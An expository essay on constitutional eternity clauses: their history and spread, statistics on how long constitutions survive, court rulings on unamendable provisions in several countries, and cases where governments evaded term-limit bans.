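Scholars also disagree about what to count as a constitution. A larger dataset, hosted by the University of Göttingen, covers 860 written constitutions from 1776 to the end of 2015. It includes the constitutions of American states before they joined the federal union and German states before unification, as well as charters that kings granted to their subjects. Roznai's collection starts in 1789, so it misses the first modern unamendable clauses, the American ones of 1776 and 1777.

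According to the Göttingen data, 57 national constitutions were in force in Europe and post-socialist Central Asia at the end of 2015. Sixteen banned certain amendments outright, 19 only set a higher hurdle for amending selected parts, and three did both. Nineteen of the 57, or one in three, therefore contained an eternity clause. This total excludes Germany, because the dataset's compiler counts its clause as a higher hurdle in view of Article 146. Including Germany would bring the total to 20.

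About four in five of the world's constitutions contain a special entrenchment clause. This is much higher than the share with unamendable clauses because it also counts temporary bans on amendment and rules requiring higher majorities to amend particular articles.

### What the clauses protect, and how they spread

Drafters have most often used eternity clauses to protect the republican form of government. Twenty-two European constitutions between 1798 and 2015 included such a clause, usually modeled on the French one of 1884. Portugal adopted a similar clause in 1911, Georgia in 1921, Turkey in 1924, Greece and Albania in 1925, and Italy in 1947. Most of these countries had just removed a monarch, and Georgia had left the Russian Empire.

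Unamendable clauses spread slowly until 1945. After the Second World War, the Germans used them to protect democracy and basic rights. France's African colonies, which began to win independence in the late 1950s, all copied the French republican clause, as did some of their neighbours. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, eleven post-socialist countries, from Romania to Kosovo, adopted eternity clauses between 1991 and 2008.

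The lists of protected subjects also grew longer. Romania's covers the republic, territorial integrity, the independence of the courts, political pluralism and the official language, and it forbids any amendment that would eliminate citizens' fundamental rights. Portugal's constitution of 1976, written after a revolution, protected 15 subjects. One was the collectivisation of the main means of production, a commitment that parliament removed by amendment in 1989. Over two centuries, drafters have made almost every kind of constitutional rule unamendable, or at least harder to amend than other provisions.

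None of this is good evidence that the clauses work. Drafters tend to copy them from a former colonial power or an admired neighbour at a founding moment, when few of the people involved want to do what the clauses forbid, so any burden falls on later politicians.

### What became of the earliest clauses

The table shows how nine early or well-known attempts ended. The two oldest each declared an entire law permanent, and the others protected particular provisions.

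| Law or constitution | What it declared permanent | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark and Norway, King's Law, 1665 | absolute monarchy | new constitutions in Norway (1814) and Denmark (1849) |
| Carolina, Fundamental Constitutions, 1669 | the whole text | revised version in 1670, others up to 1698 |
| Pennsylvania, Charter of Privileges, 1701 | liberty of conscience | new state constitution, 1776 |
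| New Jersey, 1776 | annual elections, jury trial, articles on religion | new constitution, 1844 |
| Delaware, 1776 | declaration of rights, two-chamber legislature, a bar on importing slaves | new constitution, 1792 |
| Georgia, 1777 | yearly expiry of the assembly | new constitution, 1789 |
| Helvetic Republic (Switzerland), 1798 | representative democracy | new constitution in 1802, end of the republic in 1803 |
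| France, 1884 | the republic | parliament gave Marshal Pétain power to write a new constitution, July 1940 |
| Albania, 1925 | the republic | monarchy, 1928 |

Each of these attempts ended when someone with enough power wrote a new document, not through two-step amendment. In Denmark that person was the king, Frederick VII, who gave up absolute rule in 1848 and signed a constitution the following year. The law that his ancestor had declared valid for all time had lasted 184 years there, longer than any eternity clause except Norway's.

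The English proprietors of Carolina changed their minds much sooner. Their secretary, John Locke, had helped draft a text that was to remain the "sacred and unalterable form and rule of government of Carolina forever". Within a year the proprietors issued a different version, and they were still revising it in 1698. The colonists' assembly never ratified it.

New Jersey's constitution of July 1776 had no amending procedure, but it required each legislator to swear not to assent to any law that would repeal certain provisions. The arrangement lasted 68 years. The constitution of 1844 kept trial by jury but replaced annual elections for the upper house with three-year terms. It also banned religious tests for office, whereas an article covered by the old oath had promised civil rights and access to office only to Protestants.

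A promise can survive the document that contained it. Pennsylvania's charter of 1701 could be amended with the consent of the governor and six-sevenths of the assembly, except for its first article, on liberty of conscience, which was to stand "inviolably for ever". The charter ended with independence, but the state's new constitution guaranteed freedom of conscience again, so the promise counts as kept. Albania kept an unamendable clause but changed what it protected. When President Ahmet Zogu made himself king in 1928, his new constitution retained the ban on changing the form of government but applied it to the monarchy instead of the republic. It also declared national independence unamendable. Italy invaded in April 1939, and an Albanian assembly offered the crown to the Italian king.

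These are the cases historians remember, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Nearly all of them ended through replacement or overthrow, and an eternity clause gives no legal protection against either.

### Norway, the clause that lasted

Norway has the oldest eternity clause still in force. An assembly wrote the constitution in the spring of 1814, after Denmark lost Norway to Sweden in the Napoleonic wars, and adopting the clause was its last act. The clause let parliament make only "modifications in particular cases, which do not alter the spirit of this Constitution". The regent, the Danish prince Christian Frederik, probably proposed it. The Danish King's Law had made the idea of an unalterable constitution familiar, and the assembly's leading lawyers had studied American and French constitutions in Copenhagen.

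The clause was soon tested in November 1814, when the Norwegian parliament rewrote the constitution to accept a union with Sweden under the Swedish king. The constitution survived that union, which ended in 1905, and the German occupation of 1940 to 1945. The vague wording probably helped the clause last. A clause that protects a "spirit" rarely clearly rules out any particular amendment, so Norwegian politicians have had little reason to remove it.

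Greece put similar wording into its constitutions of 1864, 1927, 1952 and 1968, and none of them is still in force. The contrast suggests that Norway's clause benefited from the country's political history more than it shaped that history, although two countries are too few to settle the question.

### How long constitutions live

An eternity clause normally lapses with its constitution, so the lifespan of constitutions gives a rough idea of how long the clause will last. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) listed every new constitution they could find in independent states from 1789 to 2006. They counted a constitution as ended once a country formally suspended it or replaced it without following its amending procedure. Countries had replaced 518 of the 792 constitutions and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force.

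The paper's model accounts for constitutions that are still in force. On average a constitution lasted 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, about 7 percent lasted less than two years, and 19 percent survived to age 50, although another passage of the paper gives that last figure as 25 percent. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The definition overstates how long some constitutions lasted, because it counts one that everybody ignores as in force until someone formally ends it.

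Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton later expanded the work into a 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, and descriptions of it disagree about the median lifespan of a constitution. The University of Illinois's page gives 19 years, while the publisher's page gives nine. The publisher's figure may be more than a misprint, since the project's earlier estimates included a median of eight. Nineteen is still the better figure because it agrees with the 2007 survival estimate.

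With a median of 19 years it is possible to work out how many constitutions should reach a great age, if the risk of death is the same every year. Call the yearly risk *r*. Half survive 19 years, so (1 − *r*)^19 = 0.5, which makes *r* about 3.6 percent. The share still alive after *t* years is then 0.5^(*t*/19):

- after 50 years, 16 percent;
- after 100 years, 2.6 percent;
- after 200 years, 0.07 percent, or about one in 1,500.

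However, a constitution's risk of ending changes with age. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk peaks at about the ages of 10 and 35 and that constitutions begin to settle only when they are nearly 50. A post on I-CONnect, a blog about comparative constitutional law, instead describes a single peak of about 27 endings per 1,000 constitutions at the age of 15 and a steady fall until 50. That curve doesn't fit a median lifespan of 19 years, because if the yearly risk never rose above 2.7 percent, nearly 60 percent of constitutions would still be in force at 19. Both accounts agree that the risk eventually falls with age. There are too few constitutions older than 50 to say much about their risk, but old ones can still be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

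Part of the fall in risk may come from mixing stable and unstable countries. Suppose half of all constitutions belong to countries where the median life is 10 years and half to countries where it is 40, with constant risk inside each group. The overall median would still be about 19 years, but the short-lived constitutions would die off first, so the survivors would increasingly come from the stable group. About 23 percent would reach the age of 50 and about 9 percent would reach 100, and the latter is more than three times the share given by the simple calculation.

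The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports Ginsburg and Melton's finding that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had ever reached 100 years. That is 1.6 percent, but it understates the chance of survival, because most of the 900 were too recent to have reached that age. The simple calculation clearly fails for the oldest constitutions. Even if all 900 had been old enough, it would predict fewer than one aged 200 or more, but in 2014 there were two, the American at 225 years and the Norwegian at 200.

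### Does a ban lengthen a constitution's life?

No one appears to have published a direct test of this. The nearest evidence concerns amendment in general. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedures to estimate how easy it was to amend, after allowing for other influences on how often countries amend. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

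They explain this through the choices of a president or prime minister who wants to do something the constitution prevents. Such a leader can obey the constitution, change it by amendment or favorable interpretation, or replace it. Making amendment harder removes the second option. Some leaders will then obey, particularly if they expect others to resist a breach, and some will write a new constitution. An eternity clause rules out amendment on the subjects it covers, so on this theory it should make replacement more likely whenever a powerful leader wants to change something it protects.

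The finding may not apply directly to eternity clauses, because most of them cover a few principles and leave the rest of the text open to amendment, as Germany's does. Calm countries may also choose easy amending rules because they are calm, in which case the rules did not cause their stability. The bias could run the other way for eternity clauses, since countries often adopt them after a dictatorship or a war, when any new constitution is at risk.

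A proper test would need to compare countries with similar histories, and much of the material for one exists. The Comparative Constitutions Project, which grew out of the same research, records whether each constitution has unamendable parts and which parts they are, according to the survey questions listed in Constitute's *Unamendable provisions*. But more than half of the natural test cases are recent. A constitution from 1991 is 35 years old, so it has not yet reached the age at which the survival estimates are most informative.

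### When the clause outlives the constitution

A constitution's lifespan is an imperfect guide to how long its clauses last. France's ban on revising the republican form of government lost all effect in 1940, when Pétain's Vichy regime abolished the republic in practice. The drafters of the 1946 constitution restored the ban, and the 1958 constitution that replaced it still contains the ban today. The clause has now been part of three constitutional orders, although the drafters of the later two had no legal obligation to repeat it.

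A new constitution often keeps much of the old one. Across 92 features, Elkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, compared with 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments.

Repeating a clause in this way can make a promise much more likely to last a century. With the constant yearly risk of 3.6 percent used earlier, 2.6 percent of promises last 100 years. If half of all new constitutions repeat the old one's clause, the yearly risk of losing the promise falls to 1.8 percent, its median life doubles to 38 years, and about 16 percent of promises last 100 years. The one-half figure is an assumption, as nobody seems to have measured how often drafters carry an eternity clause over.

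A clause can also be weakened or deleted while its constitution remains in force, as parts of Portugal's were in 1989, but no one appears to have published the rate at which this happens. The Göttingen dataset records when countries introduced, modified or deleted entrenchment clauses, so a researcher could divide the number of weakened or deleted eternity clauses by the total number of years such clauses have been in force. Each change would need checking first, because Greece, Portugal and Turkey at various times adopted longer lists of protected subjects, which does not weaken a clause. The resulting rate would be a minimum, because a clause that judges reinterpret or officials ignore keeps its wording and would count as unchanged.

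## Do courts enforce unamendable clauses?

Courts have rarely enforced unamendable clauses, and have often done so when democracy was in no danger. Judges in Turkey and Czechia have used eternity clauses to annul amendments, which German judges have not done. Judges in India, Colombia and Slovakia have annulled amendments even though their constitutions contain no such clause. In Honduras and Bangladesh, judges set aside the unamendable clause itself.

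### Europe's courts from 1945 to 2016

The broadest evidence comes from *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* by Michael Hein, the Göttingen political scientist who compiled the dataset of entrenchment clauses. Hein analysed 153 decisions on amendments that European constitutional and supreme courts issued between 1945 and 2016. He asked whether the judges' behaviour was compatible with democracy, and examined seven factors that might explain the variation, including the subject of the case, the type of procedure and the legacy of socialist rule.

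The judges mostly refrained from annulling amendments, and Hein considered most of the annulments they did issue "democracy-adverse". Three factors explain most of the pattern: how democratic the country was in practice, how politicized judicial appointments were, and how fragmented the party system was. Entrenchment clauses encouraged judicial review, in most cases by giving claimants and judges an opportunity for it.

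Hein's companion paper, *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, covers fewer decisions from the same countries and years (114), probably because it uses a narrower rule for what to include. (Militant democracy is the idea that a democracy may restrict people who want to abolish it.) In 28 of the decisions, about a quarter, judges invalidated an amendment by citing an entrenchment clause, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990. Hein thinks only about a third of these 28 protected something essential and the rest illegitimately restricted democratic self-rule. He concludes that the clauses are not an effective defence of democracy. He later published an article on the same question in the International Journal of Constitutional Law (2020).

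The number of annulments is more certain than their effect, because scholars disagree about which rulings protected democracy. Hein's category includes eternity clauses but also clauses that only make amendment harder. Like the German case law, his counts omit amendments that politicians dropped before a court could review them. His most reliable finding is that courts usually do not annul amendments.

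### How judges acquired the power

Few constitutions expressly allow judges to review an amendment. *Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments* (Gözler, 2008) gives Turkey, Chile and Romania as examples of those that do. Romania's court must rule on a proposed amendment within ten days, before parliament considers it. The court halted proposals in 1996 and 2000. In 2003 it objected to parts of a third proposal, and parliament changed the text. When opponents then challenged the finished amendment, the court answered that it could review only proposals, not amendments parliament had already approved.

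Elsewhere, judges have mostly claimed the power themselves. Tommasini (2024), in *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments*, estimates that about two-thirds of the courts that can review amendments gave themselves that power. Many of the others have extended their power beyond what their constitutions seem to allow. His preliminary list includes 43 countries where a national court has at some time claimed the power to review amendments, or even the original constitution, without explicit authority.

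Judges command neither soldiers nor money, so it is puzzling that politicians let them strike down constitutional amendments. Tommasini argues that judges estimate how likely politicians are to retaliate and act when the risk is low. They may wait until political competition is strong, because a divided political class finds it harder to punish a court. They may also announce the power in a judgment that gives the ruling coalition the result it wants, or in a minor case that nobody thinks worth a fight. He draws these tactics from Colombia, India and Malaysia, where the judges succeeded, so his study can't show how often the tactics fail.

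### India: the doctrine that survived

On 24 April 1973, India's Supreme Court claimed the power to block amendments to the constitution's basic structure, but upheld most of what the government wanted. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, had challenged the state's land reforms. The majority, seven judges to six, argued that to amend a constitution means to change it while keeping its identity, so Parliament could not alter the basic structure. They upheld an amendment that restored Parliament's power to restrict fundamental rights, and struck down only a passage that stopped courts from checking whether certain laws really served their stated social aims.

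Indira Gandhi's government retaliated anyway. The next day it announced that A. N. Ray, one of the dissenters, would be chief justice. He was promoted over three more senior judges from the majority, and all three resigned. In June 1975 a court in Allahabad voided Gandhi's own election to parliament, and she declared a state of emergency. Parliament then passed an amendment that barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. In November the Supreme Court struck down that provision. Four of the five judges had dissented in 1973, yet they applied the doctrine as settled law. Gandhi kept her seat because Parliament had also rewritten the electoral law retroactively and the judges accepted the new version.

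In 1976 Parliament tried to override the doctrine by adding clauses to the constitution that barred courts from questioning any amendment and stated that the amending power had no limits. Gözler uses this as his example of an express ban on review. The Supreme Court struck down both clauses in *Minerva Mills* in 1980, reasoning that the limits on the amending power were part of the basic structure and that Parliament could not use a limited power to make that power unlimited. Parliament had tried a form of two-step amendment, and the Court blocked the first step. Gandhi was back in office by then, and her government left the ruling in place.

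The judges have also used the doctrine to protect their own position. Since the 1990s senior judges have in effect chosen new members of the higher courts. In 2014 Parliament voted almost unanimously to give this task to a commission of six, including the law minister and two outsiders, and more than half of the states ratified the amendment. The Supreme Court annulled the amendment in October 2015 by four votes to one, ruling that it threatened judicial independence, and the government complied.

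### Turkey and Colombia: reviewing content as if it were procedure

Turkey's 1982 constitution expressly limits judges to reviewing the form of an amendment, and Colombia's 1991 constitution limits them to procedural errors. Judges in both countries got around this restriction by arguing that the legislature makes a procedural error when it adopts an amendment it has no power to adopt.

In February 2008, 411 of the 550 members of the Turkish parliament voted to amend two constitutional articles, on equality and on education, so that women could wear headscarves at universities. Article 4 of the constitution protects the secular republic by barring even proposals to amend the articles it covers. On 5 June the Constitutional Court annulled the amendments by nine votes to two. The majority held that the amendments would indirectly alter secularism, so no deputy could validly have proposed them,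 and that an invalid proposal was a defect of form. According to *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (Suteu 2024), the judges called secularism an essential condition of democracy and a guarantor of religious freedom.

The ban on headscarves lasted about two more years in practice. In September 2010 voters approved amendments that enlarged the Court from 11 permanent members to 17. That autumn the national council for higher education told Istanbul University that lecturers could not send students out of class for wearing a headscarf, and other universities relaxed their rules too. In 2013 the government lifted the ban for most civil servants by changing a regulation. Parliament never passed the annulled amendment again, and Article 4 reads as it did in 2008. Officials had deprived the judgment of most of its effect. Whether they did the same to the clause depends on whether secularism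 ever required the ban.

Turkish judges had used the same unamendable principles in banning parties. Suteu cites a count of 27 bans between 1961 and 2019, mostly of Kurdish parties and parties that judges thought were promoting political Islam. In 1998 the Constitutional Court dissolved the Welfare Party, which had recently led the government. Suteu argues that by narrowing what Turkish democracy could include, the Court helped erode competition between parties and eased the way for the AKP, the religious conservative party that has governed since 2002.

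In 2003 Colombia's Constitutional Court held that the power to reform the constitution does not include the power to replace it with a different one. In 2005 the Court accepted an amendment that allowed one re-election, and President Álvaro Uribe went on to win a second term. His supporters then sought a referendum on a third term, but on 26 February 2010 the Court annulled the law that called it, by seven votes to two. The majority found serious procedural violations, including campaign spending far above the legal limit. They also held that a third term would replace the constitution, because a president in office for twelve years could shape the bodies meant to check him.

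Uribe was very popular, and his allies in the Senate had elected most of the judges, but he accepted the ruling the same day. This was easier because his camp could win without him, and his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the election that summer. Even so, the case is among the strongest examples of judges enforcing a limit that a powerful leader wanted to remove.

### Czechia and Slovakia: obedience and an override

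The Czech constitution forbids any change to the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by the rule of law. In March 2009 the opposition brought down the government, and nearly all parties wanted an early election. Because the ordinary route to one was slow, parliament passed a one-off measure, the *Constitutional Act on the Shortening the Fifth Term of Office* (2009), which ended the lower house's term by 15 October. Deputies backed it by 172 votes to 9, and senators by 56 to 8. Parliament had shortened a term in the same way in 1998 without a court challenge.

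This time Miloš Melčák, an independent deputy, complained that he had a right to serve the full four years. On 1 September, about five weeks before voting was due to start, the Constitutional Court suspended the election. Respekt's *Fleet Sheet* (2009), a news digest, reported that President Václav Klaus called the suspension "activist and unprecedented". The Court annulled the constitutional act and the president's decision on 10 September, 15 days after receiving the complaint, according to the dates in its press release, *The Constitutional Court Annulled the Constitutional Act and Decision of the President* (2009).

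The Court had express authority to review only "laws", but it decided that constitutional acts could count as such. Its judgment, *Pl. ÚS 27/09* (2009), distinguished amending the constitution from breaching it. An amendment removes or replaces a rule for everyone, while this act left the rule on terms of office in place and suspended it once, for a single parliament. The Court therefore considered it "a constitutional act only in form, but not in substance". PRI's *constitutional debate erupts early elections are canceled* (2009) summarized the ruling as requiring parliament to change the rules permanently and before it needs the change. An analyst interviewed for the story objected that the ruling violated the power of the people and of the bodies they elect.

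Suteu finds the Court's comparison with Weimar hard to justify. The deputies were shortening their own term, which is much less dangerous than extending it, and both chambers, the prime minister and the president agreed to it. The delay also had political effects. In the May 2010 election, the Social Democrats, who had led the polls, did much worse than expected, and new parties broke through. The ruling therefore seems to fit Hein's category of decisions that restrict self-government.

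The Court's argument about precedent was stronger than its argument about the emergency. If three-fifths of parliament can suspend any constitutional rule for one occasion, the rules protect nobody when they matter most. The politicians obeyed the ruling and within weeks added a general procedure that lets three-fifths of the deputies dissolve the lower house. They did not use it in 2009, to avoid another challenge, but the deputies used it to dissolve the house in August 2013. The ruling therefore improved the constitution, although it deprived voters of an election that nearly all their representatives wanted.

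In 2014 Slovakia's parliament amended the constitution to require all judges, including those already in office, to pass a background check based on information from the national security agency. The Constitutional Court annulled this requirement on 30 January 2019. Slovakia has no eternity clause, but the Court found that the constitution has an implicit core, which includes the separation of powers and the independence of judges. The terms of nine of the Court's thirteen members were due to end in mid-February.

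In December 2020 Slovakia's parliament passed an amendment barring the Constitutional Court from deciding whether a constitutional act conforms to the constitution. The ban took effect in January 2021 and still stands. India's Parliament passed almost the same ban in 1976, but the Supreme Court annulled it. When Slovakia's parliament acted, the Constitutional Court's doctrine that it could review constitutional acts was less than two years old, and most of the judges who had announced it had left the Court.

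### When judges set the clause aside

Judges in Honduras set aside an unusually thorough ban on presidential re-election. The 1982 constitution barred presidents from ever serving again, and another article made both the ban and itself unamendable. Officials who proposed changing the ban were to lose their posts at once. When soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in 2009, after he had promoted a poll on a new constitution, his opponents cited these rules to justify his removal.

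In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and chose their replacements. Hernández became president in 2014. A former president and a group of deputies from Hernández's party then asked the chamber to disregard the constitution's unamendable ban on presidential re-election. In April 2015 the chamber agreed, holding that the ban and its penalties violated the rights to free expression and political participation protected by human rights treaties. Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

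The eternity clause forbade amendments, but nobody had amended the constitution. Instead, the judges reinterpreted it in an extreme way, setting one part of the original text against another and declaring the unamendable part inapplicable. Their argument from human rights was weak. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the main treaty they had relied on, advised that there is no human right to unlimited presidential re-election. That same year, judges in El Salvador opened the way to a president's re-election.

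Bangladesh is harder to judge, because the clause itself was partisan. Its Supreme Court had adopted the Indian doctrine in 1989. In 2011 the governing Awami League used its huge majority to pass the Fifteenth Amendment while the main opposition party boycotted the vote. The amendment abolished the neutral caretaker governments that had overseen elections. It also inserted Article 7B, which barred later parliaments from amending roughly a third of the constitution, including the preamble, the fundamental principles and rights, and provisions on the constitution's "basic structures".

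Mass protests drove Bangladesh's Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina from the country in August 2024. Days later, with protesters outside the court, the chief justice and five other judges of the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, resigned. In December two High Court judges struck down the Fifteenth Amendment's abolition of the caretaker system, along with Article 7B. They used the judge-made basic structure doctrine to void a written clause meant to protect that structure. Appeals followed, some from people who wanted the entire Fifteenth Amendment annulled. In November 2025 the Appellate Division restored the caretaker system for later elections. In February 2026, on the day of the general election, voters approved a charter of constitutional reforms, including new fundamental principles of the kind that Article 7B had made unamendable.

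Unlike the Honduran judges, the judges in Dhaka restored a safeguard for fair elections and removed a restriction that one party had imposed on all later parliaments. In both cases, though, new judges took over the senior bench before the clause was set aside.

### Who appoints, who obeys and who can change the court

The table sets out how politicians in these countries could influence their courts when the rulings came.

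| Country | Who chose the judges | What parliament needed to amend the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1973 | the government, after consulting the chief justice | two-thirds of those voting in each house, and for some subjects half the states |
| Turkey, 2008 | the president, mostly from lists drawn up by other bodies | three-fifths, with a referendum below two-thirds |
| Czechia, 2009 | the president, with the Senate's consent | three-fifths in both chambers |
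| Colombia, 2010 | the Senate, from lists by the president and two high courts | majorities in two successive sessions |
| Slovakia, 2019 | the president, from parliament's nominees | three-fifths of the single chamber |
| Honduras, 2015 | Congress | two-thirds, in two successive yearly sessions |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | in effect the government | two-thirds of the single chamber |

Appointments strongly influence how courts rule, but the effect is slow. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a firm secularist who had once headed the Court, had appointed most of the Turkish judges of 2008, and they defended the secular order he supported. Hernández's allies in Congress got a sympathetic chamber by removing judges mid-term. In Colombia, by contrast, fixed eight-year terms and nominations from three sources allowed judges to vote against the president whose coalition had elected them. One of the two dissenters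 in 2010 had been Uribe's legal adviser.

A ruling also needs people to carry it out. Rulings that cancel an election or referendum are easier to enforce, because officials comply by doing nothing and holding the vote anyway would take an organised effort. The Turkish ruling depended on thousands of lecturers and university guards turning students away every day, and it had no effect once their superiors stopped asking them to.

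The majorities in the table do not fully explain the outcomes. Czech politicians had the votes to curb their court in 2009, since more than three-fifths of both chambers had just backed the act it annulled, but they changed the election rules instead. Slovak politicians had the votes in 2020 and did curb their court. Part of the difference may be that the Czech judges could point to a written clause. A party that attacked them for enforcing it would have had to explain why the clause should not count, whereas Slovak politicians could say that the judges had invented the limit. India's doctrine has no written basis either, but it probably survived because it had time to become established. By 1980 the judges had applied it under a hostile government and through an emergency, and the opposition parties that won the 1977 election had reason to be grateful for it.

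Hein's third factor, party fragmentation, fits this account if Tommasini is right that fragmented parties find it harder to assemble a majority to amend the constitution against a court. But the Czech and Slovak parliaments were both fragmented, and only one refrained from such an amendment.

### The argument over the last word

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, has argued that an amendment that violates an eternity clause is no different in substance from a statute that violates the constitution, so judges who may annul such a statute may also annul such an amendment. Without judges, the clause would depend on the restraint of the majority it is meant to bind. This is a good argument when the constitution contains an eternity clause. Where it contains none, Gözler holds that judges have no basis for reviewing an amendment's content. He rejects attempts to find one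 in the meaning of the word "amend", principles above the constitution, or a ranking among the constitution's own provisions. He therefore considers the Indian and Slovak rulings seizures of power, whatever good they did.

The democratic objection applies even when the constitution contains a written clause. Tommasini calls the review of amendments arguably the strongest power a court can have, because it gives judges the last word on the fundamental law. Clauses about democracy, secularism or national unity are so broad that judges decide cases by choosing what the clauses mean. Suteu adds that misuse is most likely in fragile democracies, which are also the most likely to adopt such clauses, but that it can happen in stable countries too.

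Her Israeli example shows how far judges can go without an unamendable clause. In 1965 Israel's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an Arab-led list from an election because the list did not accept Israel as an eternal Jewish state, although no statute allowed the exclusion. Israel's basic laws have constitutional rank. In 2021 the Court rejected 15 petitions against a basic law that defined Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. The judges called the law declaratory, and only the one Arab judge dissented. On 1 January 2024 the Court annulled an amendment to a basic law by eight votes to seven. The amendment would have stopped courts from overturning government decisions as unreasonable.

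Defenders of review can reply that judicial restraint also does damage. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary used amendments and a new constitution to entrench itself. Some scholars hoped the Constitutional Court would annul the worst changes, but it did not, and the government later reduced the court's powers. Suteu notes that other scholars now want judges to give up their restraint and weigh the combined effect of many amendments, since a government can dismantle a democracy through changes that each look tolerable. However, a government with enough votes to pass such a series usually has enough to remake the court, as Hungary's did.

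Judges are therefore most useful early, while they are still independent and a government still expects consequences for defying them. At that stage they can mainly gain time. The Colombian ruling kept one president from a third consecutive term, and five years later Congress abolished presidential re-election.

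## How have governments changed rules they were forbidden to change?

Governments that wanted to change a protected rule have rarely broken it openly. Portugal's parliament rewrote the list of provisions it was not allowed to amend. Presidents in Niger, Congo-Brazzaville and Guinea replaced the whole constitution, and El Salvador's president relied first on judges and then on a faster amending procedure. Most recent cases concern presidential term limits, which sitting leaders have the strongest personal reason to escape.

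### Portugal rewrites its own list

Young officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship on 25 April 1974, and the governments that followed nationalised the banks, insurers and much of heavy industry. An elected assembly finished a new constitution two years later. Its Article 290 listed 15 things that every amendment had to respect. Most were familiar, such as the republic, free elections and independent courts, but two fixed the economic system. One protected the "collective appropriation of the principal means of production", of land and of natural resources, along with the elimination of monopolies and large estates. The other protected the democratic planning of the economy. A separate article called the nationalisations since the revolution "irreversible conquests of the working classes".

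By the late 1980s Portugal had joined the European Community, and few politicians outside the Communist Party still wanted such an economy. Aníbal Cavaco Silva's centre-right Social Democrats won 148 of the 250 seats in parliament in 1987, but an amendment needed 167 votes, so he needed the Socialists' 60. In 1988 parliament loosened the rule with a statute that let the state sell minority stakes in its companies. That October the two parties agreed on an amendment, which became law in July 1989 despite Communist opposition.

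The new text, renumbered Article 288, protects the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership instead of collective appropriation, and economic plans within a mixed economy instead of democratic planning. Parliament also deleted the protection for grassroots organisations' role in local government, which cut the list to 14 items. The "irreversible" nationalisations could now be reversed under a framework law, and the government later sold most of the companies.

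Portuguese lawyers disagreed about whether parliament could do this. Jorge Miranda, a law professor who had sat in the assembly of 1975–76, defended the method, known in Portugal as double revision. In his view, the list was not itself protected from amendment, so deputies could amend it by the usual two-thirds majority and then change the rules it had covered. J. J. Gomes Canotilho, another leading constitutional lawyer, regarded this as a break with the constitution, because the list could not restrain a majority that was free to amend it first.

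Even those who accepted Miranda's argument could object to the 1989 amendment, because parliament changed the list and the protected rules in a single law, so the old list was arguably still in force when the deputies voted on the rest. No court annulled the amendment, and the constitution obliges the president to sign any amendment that parliament has passed. Parties with more than four-fifths of the seats had agreed to it, and officials treated it as law from then on. If law rests on acceptance, as Hart believed, this made the amendment valid. The economic commitment counts as revised, since a weaker promise on the same subject still binds, but parliament abandoned the guarantee for the nationalisations after 13 years.

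### Replacing the constitution: Niger, Congo-Brazzaville and Guinea

A president who lacks the votes in parliament for a two-step amendment, or who faces a clause that protects itself, can ask voters for a new constitution instead.

Niger's 1999 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms and barred any revision of that limit. Mamadou Tandja's second term ended in December 2009. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) describes how he tried to stay in office.

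1. In May 2009 Tandja announced a referendum that would give him three more years without an election and open the way to a constitution with no limit on terms.
2. The Constitutional Court advised that the referendum was unlawful because the limit was unamendable. Tandja dissolved parliament the same month.
3. In June the Court formally annulled the plan. Tandja replaced the judges and began to rule by decree, under emergency powers that required the approval of the parliament he had dissolved.
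4. In August the opposition boycotted the referendum, which passed with a reported 90 percent. The new constitution let a president serve any number of terms.
5. West African governments suspended Niger from their regional bloc, and the United States and the European Union froze aid.
6. On 18 February 2010, about two months after Tandja's original term would have ended, soldiers overthrew him.

Niger adopted another constitution that year, which restored both the two-term limit and the ban on changing it. Mahamadou Issoufou, elected in 2011, obeyed the limit and handed over to an elected successor in 2021. Two years later the presidential guard overthrew that successor and suspended the constitution. The coup leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani, became president in 2025 for a five-year transition.

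In Congo-Brazzaville, the replacement constitution lasted. Denis Sassou Nguesso had ruled from 1979 to 1992 and again since 1997. The 2002 constitution allowed two seven-year terms, banned any amendment to the number of terms, and barred candidates over 70. He was 71 when his government held a referendum on a new constitution in October 2015. Security forces fired on protesters in the days before the vote, and the government admitted four deaths. Officials reported that about 93 percent had voted yes. The new constitution allowed three five-year terms, dropped the upper age limit and reset the count of terms, so Sassou Nguesso could stand in 2016, 2021 and 2026. He won the first two elections easily.

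Versteeg and colleagues classify Congo's 2015 change as an amendment that added a term. Radujko (2020) classifies it as a replacement in a master's thesis, *The Effect of Unamendable Presidential Term Limits in Francophone Africa*. That fits better because the 2015 text replaced the entire 2002 constitution. The distinction matters legally because the 2002 constitution forbade any amendment of the term limit but did not mention a new constitution.

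Guinea's constitution of 2010 also made the number and length of presidential terms unamendable. In 2019 President Alpha Condé, who had won elections in 2010 and 2015, proposed replacing it with a new constitution. Opposition parties, unions and civic groups formed the National Front for the Defence of the Constitution and marched for months, and security forces killed dozens of people. Condé still held a referendum on the new text in March 2020. Officially, about nine in ten votes were in favour. The new constitution provided for six-year terms, renewable once. Condé argued that his first two terms no longer counted, and he won a third that October.

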